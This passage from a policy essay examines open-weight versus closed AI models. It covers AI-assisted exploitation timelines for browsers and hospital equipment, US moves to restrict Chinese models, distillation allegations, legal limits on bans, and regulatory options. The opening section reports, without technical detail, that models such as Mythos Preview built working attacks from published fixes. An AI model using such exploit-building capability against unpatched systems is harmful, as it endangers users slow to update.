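|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself, human attacker | 7 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| The same browser, attacker with AI | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Hospital equipment, human attacker | 7 | 60 | 14 | 53 |
| The same equipment, attacker with AI | 7 | 60 | 2 | 65 |
| Browser, fix kept secret until it ships, attacker with AI | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
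| Hospital equipment, fix kept secret until it ships, attacker with AI | 0 | 60 | 2 | 58 |

The two days for an attacker with AI match the limit in Epoch's test. AI leaves browser users exposed for a week during an update that would otherwise be safe, but the maker can prevent this by keeping repairs secret until they ship. Ament and colleagues recommend doing so and releasing updates faster. The hospital was already exposed for 53 days, and AI adds only 12. Its larger problem is that many more people can now build the attack, and a faster browser release doesn't protect equipment that the hospital updates every two months.

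Finding more vulnerabilities can make users who are slow to install updates less safe for a while, because every published fix also gives attackers a hint about the flaw. Keeping source code private offers only partial protection. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build complete attacks from eight of 21 Windows fixes without seeing the source code.

Over a longer period, defenders have one advantage in that an installed fix removes a flaw for good, while attackers have to keep finding new ones. If AI helps developers find flaws faster than they create them, software that updates itself should become steadily safer. The claim that defenders gain as much as attackers is therefore plausible for a browser with a large security team, but much less so for a hospital with old equipment or for software that nobody maintains. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between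 attackers and defenders.

### What defenders did with their head start

AISI sees the lead that closed models have over open ones as time for defenders to prepare. This middle position doesn't require a ban on open models, but it depends on defenders using that time well.

The interval between Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3's release in August is the best test so far. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But GLM-5.3 could defeat every Firefox version that Epoch tried in the autumn. Mozilla was still publishing fixes before users received them.

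South Korea's financial regulators had recognised before the break-ins that banks needed AI to find their own weaknesses faster. Rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside systems limited their use of external AI security services. Officials had been discussing whether to relax those rules since June, and were still considering it on 8 October, a week after the breaches came to light. A bank might have partly avoided these limits by running an open model inside its own network.

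## Government inquiries and measures: how law shifts the balance

South Korea's network rules were written for another purpose, but they limited the AI tools its banks could use. A government can also limit choice deliberately. If it forbids open-weight models, or sets conditions that only the owner of an API can meet, customers have only a few closed suppliers to choose from, even when an open model is cheaper and just as good. For part of 2026, the US government considered banning Chinese models, which were the best open models.

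### How Washington came to consider a ban

American policy had favoured open weights until then. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It told the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration was more supportive. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights, but wanted the government to create a favourable environment for open models because they could become global standards.

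Some officials were already trying to restrict Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, according to an Axios report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Few hosts would have agreed to those terms, since nobody can prove that a model with trillions of parameters has no hidden flaw. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped these efforts.

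Kimi K3 revived proposals to restrict Chinese AI in July 2026. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the milder options under discussion, including limits on government purchasing and warnings about cybersecurity. Two days later, Michael Kratsios accused K3's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that amounted to theft. Stout points out that the alleged offences were fraudulent API access and the use of smuggled chips, both of which Moonshot could have committed even if it had kept K3 closed.

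*US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that a ban was still under consideration in late August, despite protests from Nvidia and other companies. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI then widened the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. It says these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

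That last judgement is much stronger than the outside researchers' estimates for K3. The volume of text isn't enough to show which is right, because billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions that a developer uses in pretraining but could be a large part of the data for the later stages, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks.

Anthropic's new defences may provide better evidence. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October the company said it had cut the reasoning outsiders could extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, which lost it some revenue and inconvenienced honest users. If distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, their next generation of models should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon afterwards to test this.

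By November the administration was discussing a much weaker measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hoped to discourage use without restrictions that would anger the industry or Beijing. The plan resembles the soft pressure that Dean Ball had predicted in July. It could also embarrass the government, because one of its own websites had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

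Congress was separately advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The China FIREWALL Act would forbid federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Department of Defense.

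| Measure | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open models | Considered in July and August, not adopted by 20 November |
| Sanctions or Entity List designations for distillation | Threatened in July, none imposed by 20 November |
| Advisory on distillation | Published in September, with recommended defences |
| Bill to promote American open models | Advancing in Congress in early September |
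| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the defence bill | Still a proposal in mid-October |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

Axios wrote in July that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Americans would still have had open models from Nvidia, Thinking Machines and others, but the best American open models were then well behind K3. By December, when Amazon released Ergo, a ban would have set American users of open models back about three months, so it would have done less to protect closed developers' prices.

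### Can a government ban a published file?

Adding a developer to the Entity List would not stop anyone from downloading its models. The list requires American companies to get a licence before they export certain goods, software or technology to a listed company, whereas a download is an import. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Americans could still download its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Stout adds that the export rules generally do not cover freely published software.

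The president could try to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives broad powers over foreign transactions in a declared emergency, but the act exempts informational materials such as books and films. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The government could argue that a model's weights are a working tool rather than information, but no court has settled the question.

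Congress has more room to act. In 2024 it passed a law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The Court relied heavily on the danger that China could collect Americans' data through the app. A model running on Airbnb's American servers need not send data to China, so Congress would need a different justification for restricting it, such as the risk of hidden flaws.

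A ban of this kind would probably apply to websites and cloud companies that distribute models. It could be quite effective for K3, because most users need a host. But it would work best against businesses that obey the law, since a criminal group with its own servers or access to a foreign host could keep using the model. The ban would therefore reduce the benefits of diffusion more than the harms.

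Closed models are much easier to switch off than open ones. In June 2026, the US required a licence for any foreigner to access Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

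#### What counts as Chinese?

Restrictions on government purchasing avoid most of these problems, because a government can decide what it buys. But they raise a harder question about models built from other models. Section 1651 covers any model "substantially derived" from a listed Chinese one, including by fine-tuning or distillation. Otherwise, a supplier could evade the restriction by downloading Qwen, retraining it slightly and changing the name.

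The definition might also cover American models that Congress wants to encourage. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 for some of Inkling's early training data, and The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* lists Inkling among the American alternatives. Whether the Department of Defense could use Inkling would depend on how officials interpreted "substantially". A large closed developer that trains everything itself would not face this uncertainty.

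### The House report's case about dependence

The two House committees that examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Congress heard a warning about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks the problem could be worse with AI, because a model is hard to trace once a company has adapted it, renamed it and put it inside other products.

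The comparison holds for tracing but is weaker on dependence. Telecommunications equipment needs the manufacturer's repairs and updates, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears or Beijing forbids further releases. A company that relies on free Chinese models would lose access to the next version, but its last download would fall behind only gradually, so it would have time to look for another supplier. DoorDash expected even its slowest replacement to take no more than six months. The loss would be a serious problem only if no other supplier were left.

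The committees make twelve recommendations, including these:

- start an American open-weight initiative;
- set a standard for recording where models come from, and require an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
- evaluate Chinese models systematically;
- keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

They also want to share more information about threats and penalise illicit distillation. On the day they published the report, their chairs urged the president to give American open-weight developers access to federal computers and to have agencies use those developers' products.

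The restriction on contract work could affect far more than the government. SpaceX, a major federal contractor, has bought Anysphere, whose Composer 2 is built on a Moonshot model. A company in that position might find it simpler to avoid Chinese models than to prove that it had used none of them in its government work. Without good American open models, many such companies would turn to closed ones. The recommendations on supply therefore matter as much as the prohibitions, but they cost money and will take longer.

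### Is a free model dumping?

In trade law, dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. If that price is below cost, officials can calculate a normal value from the cost of production. When dumped imports injure a domestic industry, the importing country can add a duty to make up the difference.

Anti-dumping law is a bad fit for K3. Moonshot gives the weights away in China too, so foreigners don't get a lower price than Chinese customers. The government could still argue that the price is below cost, but most of the cost is training, and officials would have to decide how much of it to assign to each of an unknown number of copies. A duty is also hard to apply to a download, because no shipment passes through customs.

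Stout's objection about motive is that a laboratory giving its models away could hardly recover its losses later. The weights it has already released limit what it can charge for later models. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, customers could continue to use K3 for free, so they would pay only for the improvement.

In antitrust cases over predatory pricing, American courts require a plausible way for the seller to recoup its losses. Trade law requires injury to the domestic industry instead, so Stout's objection is stronger as economics than as a defence in a dumping case.

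It also assumes that the developer itself must recover the money. The House committees say leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. A government might accept such losses to sell more robots, as Ben Thompson suggests, or to gain influence. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of exporting cheap technology and building lasting ties to a Chinese "ecosystem". This shows that some people close to the state want others to depend on Chinese technology, but it doesn't show that the strategy works.

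The committees say the companies have started to recoup their losses, citing new licences, including K3's, that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a seller needs weak competition to recover large losses, and by July several Chinese companies were competing with one another to publish strong models. The danger would be greater if American developers had left the cheap end of the market and Beijing then told its companies to close their models at the same time.

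### What Beijing might restrict

China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. Xi Jinping spoke in favour of open source on 17 July 2026 and also stressed the need for control.

Only nine days earlier, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) had reported that officials were discussing export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and considering tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology. American models such as Mythos had increased the officials' concern about security.

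Chinese companies continued to publish models. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November. Mowshowitz expects Beijing to benefit from openness for as long as it can, then stop it abruptly if the danger seems too great. He notes that Chinese developers already work under prior restraints that American defenders of open source would find intolerable.

The Chinese government could therefore end future releases of the best open models, even without a US ban. Existing copies would remain, but closed developers would face less competition with each new generation.

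### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

A government can also shut out open models through rules that don't mention them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

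Axios reported in December that David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic would be an established company under rules it had helped to write. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Companies might do that to keep out competitors, or because they feared a race and would fall behind if they slowed down alone. The likely effects of each rule are easier to judge than the motives behind it.

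The fixed cost of testing weighs most on small companies. At $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at the latest rate, while Moonshot would have paid half of its revenue at its March rate. An exemption for small developers or weaker models, which Amodei has supported, removes most of this problem.

The waiting period could help competitors. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and has to wait three months before using its new model for research. A follower without such a model can keep working at full speed and narrow the gap. The follower would also have to wait once it reached the same level, so its advantage might be temporary, but the rule does not obviously protect the leader.

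Rules about what happens after release are more likely to favour closed models. A developer can monitor customers or withdraw a dangerous model only if it controls the computers the model runs on. If the law requires either above a certain level of capability, nobody can legally publish the weights of a model that capable. There may be good security reasons for such a law, but customers would then be able to get frontier models only from closed suppliers.

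#### Europe and California

The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, though their developers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their systems, whether or not they publish the weights.

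California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they applied it. Neither SB 53 nor the European law requires developers to be able to recall a model after release.

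A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, the European threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would correspond to about 16 trillion tokens, and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ to about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 probably exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. K3's licence would probably not qualify as open source in Europe, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial terms for some users.

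Whether the rules affect Moonshot depends on enforcement. Mowshowitz presumes that Moonshot will not comply in practice and that neither government will do much about it for now. In that case the rules would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not their cheapest competitor, which is the opposite of what Sacks fears.

#### Rules that nobody outside can read

The federal government's review system may be a better example of rules that favour established companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that in August the White House planned a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the result in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published it, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

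A start-up planning to publish a strong model cannot find out what White House officials expect the way a company that regularly meets them can, and its investors may decide that the risk is too great. Ball suspects that the system would make it hard to release the weights of a model as capable as Mythos. If so, the United States would allow cheap open models but reserve the frontier for closed ones, without passing a law to do so.

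### Ways to keep both diffusion and investment

Governments have several options between banning open models and requiring all developers to publish their models. The main difficulty is deciding who should pay, because a measure that doesn't reduce closed developers' profits usually does little to lower the price of frontier models.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | Main harm it addresses |
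|---|---|---|
| Open release after a delay | The closed developer, through lost later sales | Dependence on closed or foreign suppliers |
| Public funding of open models or computing | Taxpayers | Too few developers and poor access for researchers |
| Smaller open models beside closed flagships | The developer, though the cost is usually low | High prices and lack of control in everyday work |
| Duties to grant access or make switching easier | Closed developers and cloud companies | Lock-in and unfair exclusion |
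| Merger control | Founders and investors who lose a profitable sale | Further concentration |

#### Delayed release

American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting the exemption on the condition that developers that use it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk tests.

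The length of the delay can determine whether a developer recovers its costs. In the earlier illustration, a model costs $10 billion and earns $1.5 billion a month while it leads, then $300 million a month for another year. It needs a lead of 4.3 months to break even. If the developer had to publish the weights a year after launch and earned nothing from then on, the model would need a lead of 5.3 months. If the developer had to publish after six months, it could not recover the cost, because six months at the full rate would bring in only $9 billion.

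A year's delay would protect most of the investment, but if open models generally lag closed ones by four months, the published model would be about eight months behind the best open alternative when released. It might still suit a defence contractor that cannot use Chinese models. It would be more useful to everyone else if Beijing had stopped new open releases.

The proposal also puts competition at risk. An antitrust exemption would let the few leading developers share information, and officials would have to make sure these companies discussed stolen outputs and not prices. A developer could refuse the trade if its later sales were worth more than the exemption. Compulsory release would prevent such refusals, but could lead developers to raise their early prices, as in the openness trap.

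#### Public funding

Public funding doesn't take revenue directly from closed developers, although the models it pays for may compete with theirs. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster in California. The two House chairs, both Republicans, want federal help for open-weight developers, which is close to the subsidised computing that Ball had described as a step towards "AI communism".

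Computing time is only part of the cost of a good model, and officials may choose the wrong companies. Buying American open models for work agencies already need done is cheaper and gives developers a customer. Gahntz recommends attaching structural conditions to public spending on AI. Without them, a subsidy for a start-up could benefit the large company that later buys the start-up.

#### Smaller open models

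Developers already publish smaller models voluntarily, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, without losing many sales of their flagships. The planned White House exemption for lower-cost open models would protect this practice. It would help a hospital summarise records on its own computers, for example, but would not change the number of frontier developers. It could even reduce the number of newcomers, an outcome Sam Altman hoped for in 2022.

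#### Access and switching

Gahntz favours rules that make AI systems work together and make it easier to change cloud suppliers, because these would help in most of the four scenarios for the AI market. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and is due to abolish switching charges in January 2027. Such rules reduce lock-in without requiring any company to give away its model, but they do little for customers who have only one good supplier.

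A duty to grant access would go further. It could require a closed developer to sell to competitors and small customers on the same terms it offers its partners. Under such a duty, a small hospital could have applied for Mythos Preview alongside JPMorgan Chase. The developer could still charge for its work. But every additional user makes misuse more likely, so a regulator would have to decide who qualifies, and the developer would have to pay for the checks.

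#### Merger control

Merger control can stop existing competitors from combining, but it cannot create new ones. It also has to cover deals that don't look like mergers. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, Britain's competition authority decided it could review the arrangement as a merger, then cleared it.

Nvidia's talks with Reflection, an American open-weight developer, are a harder case. Zhou reports that Nvidia had already invested about $800 million and was considering hiring the company's core team. Nvidia sells chips, which gives it a reason few other investors have to keep funding open models. But it could also design those models to run best on its own hardware, which would strengthen its hold on the chip market. If a regulator blocked the deal, Reflection would stay independent but might not have enough money to train its next model.
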